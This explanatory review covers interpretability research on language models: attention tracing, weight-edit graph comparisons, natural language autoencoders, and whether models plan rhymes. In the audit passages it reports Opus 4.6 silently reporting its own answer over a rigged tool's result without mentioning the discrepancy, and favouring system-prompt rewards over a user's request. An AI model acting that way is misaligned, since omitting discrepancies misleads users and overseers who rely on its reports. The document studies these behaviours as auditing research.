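The original attribution graphs did not show why attention heads read from particular positions. Anthropic's researchers made conjectures about this in their case studies but could not test them. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) introduced an extension that made it possible to test them.

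An attention head compares a query position, which is looking for information, with each key position it might read from. Its score for a pair of positions depends on the residual stream at both:

$$\text{score}(q,k) = x_q^T\, W_{QK}\, x_k$$

If features approximately make up each vector, with activations $a$ and decoder vectors $v$, the score splits into a sum over pairs of features:

$$\text{score}(q,k) \approx \sum_{i,j} a_i(q)\, a_j(k)\; v_i^T\, W_{QK}\, v_j$$

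The full formula also has terms for biases and reconstruction errors. A large term in the sum means a feature at the query position and another at the key position together raise the head's score. Kamath and colleagues also calculated how much each head contributed to each edge of the graph, and they call these contributions head loadings. For this they used sparse autoencoders, trained on the residual stream at every layer, instead of the CLT.

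One conjecture was that certain heads reverse the meaning of a word when the prompt asks for its opposite. Kamath and colleagues traced the change from "small" to "large" in a French prompt to a limited set of heads, whose scores depended partly on "opposite" features at the query position. When they inhibited those features, Haiku began to predict French words close in meaning to "small", such as "peu" and "faible". Another conjecture was that "correct answer" features direct attention to the right option in a multiple-choice question. The researchers lowered these features on the right option and raised them on a wrong one, and report that the results supported the mechanism. They could not trace how the model identifies the correct answer, because error nodes obscured the inputs.

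These tests are more independent than repeating the earlier interventions. The features came from newly trained dictionaries of a different type, whose training doesn't favor writing across many layers as the CLT's does. Still, both methods divide activity into sparse features, and people label the features in much the same way. If sparse coding splits or merges the relevant concepts incorrectly, both analyses could contain the same error.

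At least the new method didn't confirm everything its users expected. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow. The researchers expected the model to work out the colour of a banana first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. Instead, some heads seemed to respond when the colour and the object matched, and others when they didn't. Increasing a "red" feature and reducing a "yellow" one changed which heads attended to "banana", and the answer became "No".

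Kamath and colleagues' failure to find the expected step is only modest evidence against it, because a dictionary can lack the necessary features. The positive finding has better support. Scaling the output of a single one of these heads was enough to reverse the answer, and a head is part of the original model, whatever dictionary a researcher uses. Kamath and colleagues also calculated the eigenvalues of each head's $W_{QK}$ matrix. Along an eigenvector $x$ with eigenvalue $\mu$, matching content gives a score of

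$$x^T W_{QK}\, x = \mu\,\|x\|^2$$

so positive eigenvalues favour a match and negative ones a mismatch. The eigenvalues leaned positive for the first kind of head and negative for the second, as the hypothesis implies.

That calculation uses no features, although the researchers had used features to choose the heads. How much it adds depends on how common such a tendency is among the model's other heads. Kamath and colleagues also cite studies of open models in which researchers patched connections between components and found heads that check for consistency. Those studies did not use the same dictionary or model.

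### Changing the weights instead of the activity

Another way to reduce dependence on the tool is to change the model without using features. *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) edits a fact in a model's weights and compares the attribution graphs from before and after the edit. It uses Gemma-2-2B, a public CLT with 426,000 features, and MEMIT, an existing editing method that alters the weights of several MLP layers. In the main example, the edited model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris.

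The features that disappeared from the graph included one active on "Louvre Museum in Paris". Those that appeared included features for Rome, ancient Roman history and the papacy. Nobody used the CLT to design the edit, so this result is more informative than injecting a "Rome" feature and finding that Rome-related features rise.

The comparison still depends on the dictionary, which fits the edited model less well than the original. The median replacement score fell by about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact but barely changed on prompts about other subjects, so the dictionary was least reliable on the prompts the researchers most wanted to examine. Training the CLT further on the edited model didn't restore the score.

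The change in the graph was also hard to interpret without a filter. Across 500 edits, new features made up 94.4% of the edited model's graph. Friedman and Song kept only features that moved more than they would on prompts the edit should not affect, which reduced the share to 14.0%. Even then, some features may reflect the editing method rather than the edited fact. One early feature was among the top results for 12 of 25 edits, most of them unrelated.

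The researchers then returned to the unedited model, patched the features they had found, and measured the scores of the old and new answers. This moves the outcome measure outside the dictionary, though not the steering directions. They compared their selection with the same number of features chosen for their influence in an ordinary graph. Over 24 edits, patching the top 5% gave these median changes, in logits relative to the average token:

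| Features patched | Raising the new answer | Lowering the old answer |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit-Diff, no filter | +9.98 | −42.4 |
| Most influential, no filter | +5.90 | −41.3 |
| Circuit-Diff, filtered | +8.16 | −24.8 |
| Most influential, filtered comparison | +4.94 | −35.3 |

Comparing graphs before and after an edit clearly helped find features that promote the new answer. It did no better than an ordinary influence ranking, and sometimes worse, at finding features behind the old answer, which are the ones relevant to the model's normal computation. Friedman and Song also note earlier findings that tracing a fact doesn't reliably identify the best layer to edit. An edit can succeed by building a new route to "Rome" without altering the old route to "Paris" in an informative way.

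In a stricter use of weight editing, a researcher could predict from the unedited model's graph which edits will change the answer to a second question, then make those edits and check the answer. Neither the intervention nor the measurement would then use the dictionary.

### Explanations in plain English

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a model's internal activity in sentences, so it replaces the dictionary of features with ordinary words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two adapted copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives the vector $h$ from one layer and writes an explanation $z$. The second, the reconstructor, reads only $z$ and tries to recover the vector. Training minimises

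$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|_2^2\,\right]$$

where AR is the reconstructor. The finished NLAs recovered 60 to 80% of the variance in the vectors.

Šekrst and Geld mainly object that a sentence can identify a state without explaining it. Suppose an NLA describes a state as active on "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part, so the second could be false without making the reconstruction worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that explanations contain invented details. They recommend treating the explanations as hypotheses and looking for recurring themes.

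One way of testing these hypotheses depends on the tool being tested, as in circuit tracing. Researchers edit an explanation, reconstruct a vector from each version, and steer the model with the difference between the two. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on Claude Opus 4.6 in a test where the user asks for an odd number but the system prompt rewards even ones. The model almost always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations, steering with the resulting vector produced more odd numbers than steering with a random one. As with "Sacramento", the answer came from the original model, but the steering direction came from the tool being tested. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice but doubt that it must be a belief, since a representation of the instructions could respond in the same way.

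In another case, researchers used an attribution graph as the check. While auditing Opus 4.6 before its release, they asked it to solve an arithmetic problem, whose answer was 491, using a code tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. According to the NLA explanations, it had worked out 491 in advance and returned to that answer instead of using the tool's result.

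Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then built a graph from sparse autoencoder features, including features for "ends in 91" on the original question and "ends in 92" on the tool's output. The model attended to both but more strongly to the first. This corrects one detail of the NLA's account, because the model had not simply ignored the tool's result.

The agreement is useful because the two methods can fail in different ways. The verbaliser is a language model, so it might infer a plausible explanation, or even solve the problem itself, while writing. A sparse autoencoder can't produce a made-up explanation, though people may mislabel its features. Finding "ends in 91" features before the tool call therefore makes it much less likely that the verbaliser made up the early calculation.

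It is less certain that the early calculation caused the final answer. The graph estimates causal effects from gradients, and circuit tracing uses such a graph as a starting point for tests. Šekrst and Geld count attribution graphs among the ways to verify an NLA's claims, which is in tension with their description of a graph as a hypothesis until someone intervenes. A direct test would be to suppress the "ends in 91" features on the question and check whether the model reports 492. A behavioural test would be to make the tool return a wrong answer to a problem too hard for the model to solve in advance. If a stored answer normally outweighs the tool's, the model should report the tool's answer far more often on such a problem.

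The same audit included checks that needed no internal measurement. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one conversation that ended in a Russian reply, the NLA explanations referred to Russian before the user mentioned vodka. The researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne" and the model still answered in Russian, so the word was not essential to the language switch.

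The researchers then suspected faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. They searched for such examples and found some. This is about as independent as a check can be, because the evidence lay outside both the NLA and the model. It supports the explanation of where the behaviour came from, but doesn't settle whether the model believed the user was a Russian speaker or had only learned to associate certain English prompts with Russian replies.

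## Rhyme planning as a hypothesis tested with several tools

According to the rhyme-planning hypothesis, a model writing a rhyming couplet has candidates for the last word of the second line before it starts that line, and writes towards one of them. The hypothesis came from an attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers have since tested versions of it with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) on a later Claude model and with several methods on open models.

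A successful test could also have other explanations:

- *Improvisation.* The model writes the line without regard to its ending and looks for a rhyming word only when it needs one.
- *Rhyme bias.* The model carries the required sound forward from the first line, which favours any word with that sound, but it has no particular words in mind.
- *Word bias.* The researcher's intervention makes one word more likely wherever it could come next, and the model has no plan for where to put it.

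### The "rabbit" couplet

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected the model to improvise, with features for the rhyme and features for the meaning jointly promoting "rabbit" at the end of the line.

When the researchers traced back from "rabbit", they found an important group of features on the newline token, which marks the break between the two lines. Features on "it" activated features for the rhyming sound, and these activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The candidate words then had positive edges to "say rabbit" features at the end of the second line. The researchers had expected a different mechanism, so they are unlikely to have found this one just because they were looking for it.

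The activity at the line break depends only on the text before it, so it is the same every time the model receives this prompt. If the model ends on "rabbit" in one sample and "habit" in another, the choice between them must happen later. The plan is therefore more like a weighted list of candidate words than a final choice.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the hypothesis by intervening at the line break, where they suppressed the features for planned words and rhyming sounds and injected others. This strongly affected the probability of the last word. They then tried suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and injecting a "green" feature from another poem at each token in turn, and found an effect only at the line break.

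This result is evidence against word bias, because a feature that simply promoted "green" should also have worked just before the last word. The suppression half of the test is less informative because the "rabbit" and "habit" features were active only at the line break, so there was nothing to suppress anywhere else.

The researchers also traced the word "like" in the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features at the line break promoted comparison features, which are active before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model produced a transition that suited "habit" instead. They also resampled the whole line 500 times per experiment and found that the model restructured it to lead to the new last word.

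These are the study's best results for distinguishing a plan from a rhyme bias. "Rabbit" and "habit" rhyme, so if the model carried forward only the rhyming sound, suppressing one of the words should not change the middle of the line.

To test whether the effect extended beyond one couplet, Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" and "green" features into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. If they tried both words in every poem, that is 35 successes out of 50, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56% to 81%. Their criterion for success is unclear, because one of the lines they show for a "rabbit" injection ends in "hare".

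Most of the new endings did not rhyme. After a first line ending in "light", for example, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." A bias toward rhyme would have made such endings less likely, so it can't explain the success rate.

The 70% measures how often Haiku uses an inserted planned word, not how often it plans its rhymes. Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the CLT may lack features for some planned words, or that the model may not always plan. The same CLT can't show which explanation is right, because a missing feature and a missing plan look alike in its graphs.

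### Editing the plan in words

An NLA describes the model's activity in ordinary English, so it doesn't need a feature for each word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one on the same couplet. According to Anthropic's announcement of the method, the model was Claude Opus 4.6, so this was not a second measurement of Haiku.

The explanation at the line break included an intention to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation and steered the model with the resulting vector, the same method they used for odd and even numbers. According to Šekrst and Geld, the model then ended its line with "mouse" about half the time.

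"Mouse" doesn't rhyme with "grab it", so rhyme bias is again a poor explanation. But besides the planned word, the researchers also changed "habit" to "house" and carrots to cheese, according to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog post about the method. The steering vector may have carried this new topic. A line about a hungry animal and some cheese could easily end with "mouse" even if the model had no plan at the line break.

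A researcher could separate these explanations with two smaller edits, one that changes only the food and one that changes only the planned word. A new couplet would also be better, because Anthropic published the "rabbit" example in March 2025 and a later model may have seen it in training and remembered how it ends.

### Planning one word ahead

Rhymes are a difficult test because many words separate the supposed plan from its result. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen started with a shorter gap and a stricter definition. They count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation of a future word or concept that meets two conditions:

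1. *Forward planning.* The representation causes the model to produce that word or concept at least two tokens later.
2. *Backward planning.* The representation also causes the model to produce earlier words that make the planned one fit.

A model that continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" might represent Austin as early as the token "Texas", and ablating that representation might stop it from outputting "Austin". This would satisfy the first condition, but it would satisfy the second only if the representation also caused the model to output "is". That seems unlikely because the model can predict "is" without identifying the capital.

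The prompt "Someone who handles financial records is" provides a clearer test. The answer is "accountant", so the next word should be "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All of them usually produced "a" when it was correct, but only the largest reliably produced "an" when that was correct, and the two smallest always chose "a".

The graphs contained features for the planned noun that were active before the article. When the researchers ablated these features on prompts the model had got right, it produced "an" less often. When they multiplied the features by five on prompts it had got wrong, it produced "an" much more often. Amplifying random features did not have this effect.

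A feature for "accountant" might promote "an" directly, just because their vectors point in similar directions. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen amplified the planning features while freezing all the others. The effect became much weaker, so most of it must normally pass through intermediate features, such as those for saying "a" or "an".

The model might instead treat "an accountant" as one long word. The researchers address this with a second task, in which the model has to say "there is 1 dog left" and not "there are". The phrase "is 1 dog left" is much less plausible as a single memorised unit.

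Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect without transcoders. In *What's the plan?*, they steered 23 open models at the end of a question towards a different noun. When the original answer began with a vowel and the new one with a consonant, the models used "an" less and "a" more. Results from two quite different tools therefore suggest that models can prepare for a noun before they write its article.

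### Whole lines in open models

Hanna and Ameisen then gave the Qwen-3 models 985 first lines of couplets. In the larger models, the graphs mostly showed a process closer to improvisation, in which the model begins the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that represent this position direct attention back to the first line, where the model picks up the rhyming sound.

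To test the role of that sound, they suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and injected those from another couplet. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This effect is substantial, since the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed only about 60% of the time without intervention.

The result satisfies the first condition if the planned concept is a sound, but it doesn't rule out rhyme bias. Hanna and Ameisen therefore checked whether steering had also changed the earlier words in the line to suit the new rhyme. They removed the last word from lines written with and without steering, then had the model complete both sets while steering it towards the new rhyme. If the earlier words had changed to suit that rhyme, the model should have used it more often in the lines written with steering. It used the rhyme about equally often in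 both sets, so they found no strong backward planning.

They did find signs of planning over shorter distances. In a small minority of couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model had a feature such as "say night" already active before it wrote "in the night". Steering with such features on ordinary stories sometimes produced whole phrases that fit the feature's word. This happened more often in larger models, but the results were sensitive to steering strength.

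Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion about whole lines. Their steering vector for changing one rhyme to another is

$$s = 1.5\left(\bar{x}_{\text{new}} - \bar{x}_{\text{old}}\right)$$

where each $\bar{x}$ is the model's average activity, at one layer and position, over 85 first lines with that rhyme. They added the vector at a single token while the model read one of 20 other first lines. Steering on the last word of the line changed the rhyme in every model, usually about as often as the model rhymed without steering.

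To test for backward planning, the researchers deleted the first line and the final word of the second, then asked the model to complete the second line. Suppose a model has written a line ending in "bathed in a golden light". If it still completes the line with a word that rhymes with "light" without seeing the first line, the earlier words in the second line must have been leading to that rhyme. All 23 models produced the original rhyme more often than chance. When the researchers repeated the test on steered lines, the models produced the new rhyme at a similar rate.

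This result rules out the simplest form of improvisation, in which the earlier words have nothing to do with the rhyme. But it doesn't require a plan for the whole line, because choosing "golden" one word before "light" would be enough. The test also doesn't show whether the model represented a specific word in advance.

The two studies disagree partly because their tests differ in sensitivity. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering while the model chose its last word. The steering may have been strong enough to produce the new rhyme regardless of the words before it, which would hide a modest contribution from them. Maar and colleagues removed both influences, so only the words of the second line could guide the model. Their test should detect weaker preparation, including preparation that begins only near the end of the line.

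### Is the line break special?

Maar and colleagues also steered at the newline token, where Lindsey and colleagues had found the plan in Haiku. This had a strong effect in only two models, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B. In most of the others, they could change the rhyme only by steering at the last word of the first line.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied this difference in 14 models from three families. They first trained linear probes to predict the coming rhyme word from the model's activity. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the rhyme clearly better than one at the first word of the new line. But in general text, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

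Their second method was activation patching. They replaced a model's activity at a chosen position with its activity on a first line that had a different rhyme, and counted how often it switched to that rhyme. These are the rates when they replaced the activity at every layer:

| Model | Patching the last word of the first line | Patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
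| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break, although the probes could also decode the rhyme there in the largest Qwen and Llama models. From the probes alone, Ma and Rui would have concluded that all three families use a mechanism that only one model seems to use.

In Gemma-3-27B, the influence moved from the rhyme word to the line break at around layer 30. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads. When they patched only the path from the rhyme word through those heads to the line break, the model switched rhymes 57% of the time, compared with 63% when they replaced all the activity at the line break at the best single layer. Patching randomly chosen heads had no effect.

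The researchers used only five pairs of prompts, and the rate at the best layer varied from 40% to 90% between pairs, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The contrast with the other models is still far too large to be explained by the choice of prompts. The more important limitation is that the researchers counted patching as a success if it produced any word with the new rhyme sound. Their result therefore shows where Gemma-3-27B carries the rhyme, but not whether the model planned a particular word or was only biased toward words with that sound.

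Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to reproduce the position test on four smaller open models (0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters) using six public CLTs. In the first version, the prompt ended just before the rhyme word. Steering had almost no effect at any line break and worked only at or next to the final token. The injected word reached a substantial probability in only two of the seven combinations of model, CLT and rhyme.

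This setup left the model nothing to plan, so Jacopin also ended the prompt at a line break and let the model write the whole next line. With one CLT for Gemma-2-2B, the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme at the end stayed the same. In Haiku, injecting a planned word at the same place had instead changed how the line ended. Jacopin's result is what word bias would produce, and it makes the contrast with Haiku more convincing.

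But the two experiments used different kinds of features. Lindsey and colleagues found theirs by tracing back from a completed rhyme. Jacopin had no attribution graphs for these CLTs and instead searched for features whose decoder vectors promote rhyming words. This kind of search mostly finds features for saying a word immediately and could easily miss features for planning it.

Jacopin therefore ran a final test without any transcoder. Two poems were identical except for the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme for the fourth. Copying all the activity at the line break from the first poem to the second produced the first poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 of 1,260 without patching. That difference could easily be due to chance ($p=0.12$), and the experiment was large enough to detect a rate of 1.4%.

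Missing features can't explain this negative result. The activity at the line break differed between the two poems, so Gemma-2-2B evidently represents something about the preceding rhyme word there but doesn't use it to choose the next rhyme. Jacopin presents the findings as limiting how far the Haiku result extends, since these models are much smaller than Haiku and a larger one might work differently.

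### What the combined record supports

The tests vary in how much the researchers settled in advance and in how much they borrowed from the original discovery:

| Test | Fixed in advance, or chosen by its effect | Shared with the original discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues, Haiku | Labels and groups fixed in advance; no steering strength reported for the position test | The CLT that produced the graph |
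| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Opus 4.6 | The edit itself specified the new ending | The couplet and the line break, but not the CLT |
| Hanna and Ameisen, Qwen-3 | A fixed rule selected rhyme features; strengths chosen by manual search | Attribution graphs and sparse features, from new dictionaries |
| Maar and colleagues, 23 models | Separate lines for building and testing vectors; layer and position chosen for the largest effect | No dictionary |
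| Ma and Rui, 14 models | All layers reported for two chosen positions | No dictionary |
| Jacopin, four models | Criteria for the whole-line and patching tests registered before the runs | CLT features in the steering tests; no dictionary in the patching test |

The most useful support from outside Anthropic comes from Gemma-3-27B, where Ma and Rui, using patching, and Maar and colleagues, using steering, both found that the line break influences the rhyme. Neither method depends on a dictionary, so the line break's causal role can be found without a CLT. This makes the location reported for Haiku more believable.

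The evidence does not support a general claim that language models plan rhymes at the line break. Most of the open models keep using the last word of the first line. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because Llama-3.1-70B showed almost no effect at the line break, while the much smaller Gemma-2-9B showed one. These results don't contradict the finding about Haiku, which is a different model, but they are a good reason not to extend that finding to untested models.

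A model could also prepare for a rhyme without storing anything important at the line break, by attending to the first line as it writes and steering towards a suitable ending a few words early. Maar and colleagues' deletion test and the short phrases in the Qwen-3 study both fit this description. There is now fairly good evidence that open models prepare a word or two ahead.

The evidence for the stronger claim, that a model represents particular words before the line begins and shapes the line around them, still comes mainly from Haiku. The interventions on Haiku make improvisation and rhyme bias unlikely explanations for the "rabbit" couplet. However, all the planned-word features came from one private CLT, and the "mouse" experiment adds only modest support because the edit also changed the poem's subject.

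Repeating the "rabbit" and "habit" comparison in Gemma-3-27B would help, since its weights are public and *circuit-tracer* supports it. Researchers should find no separate features for the two words there if the model carries only a rhyming sound past the line break. If they find them, suppressing the "rabbit" features should change the middle of the line to suit "habit", as it did in Haiku.
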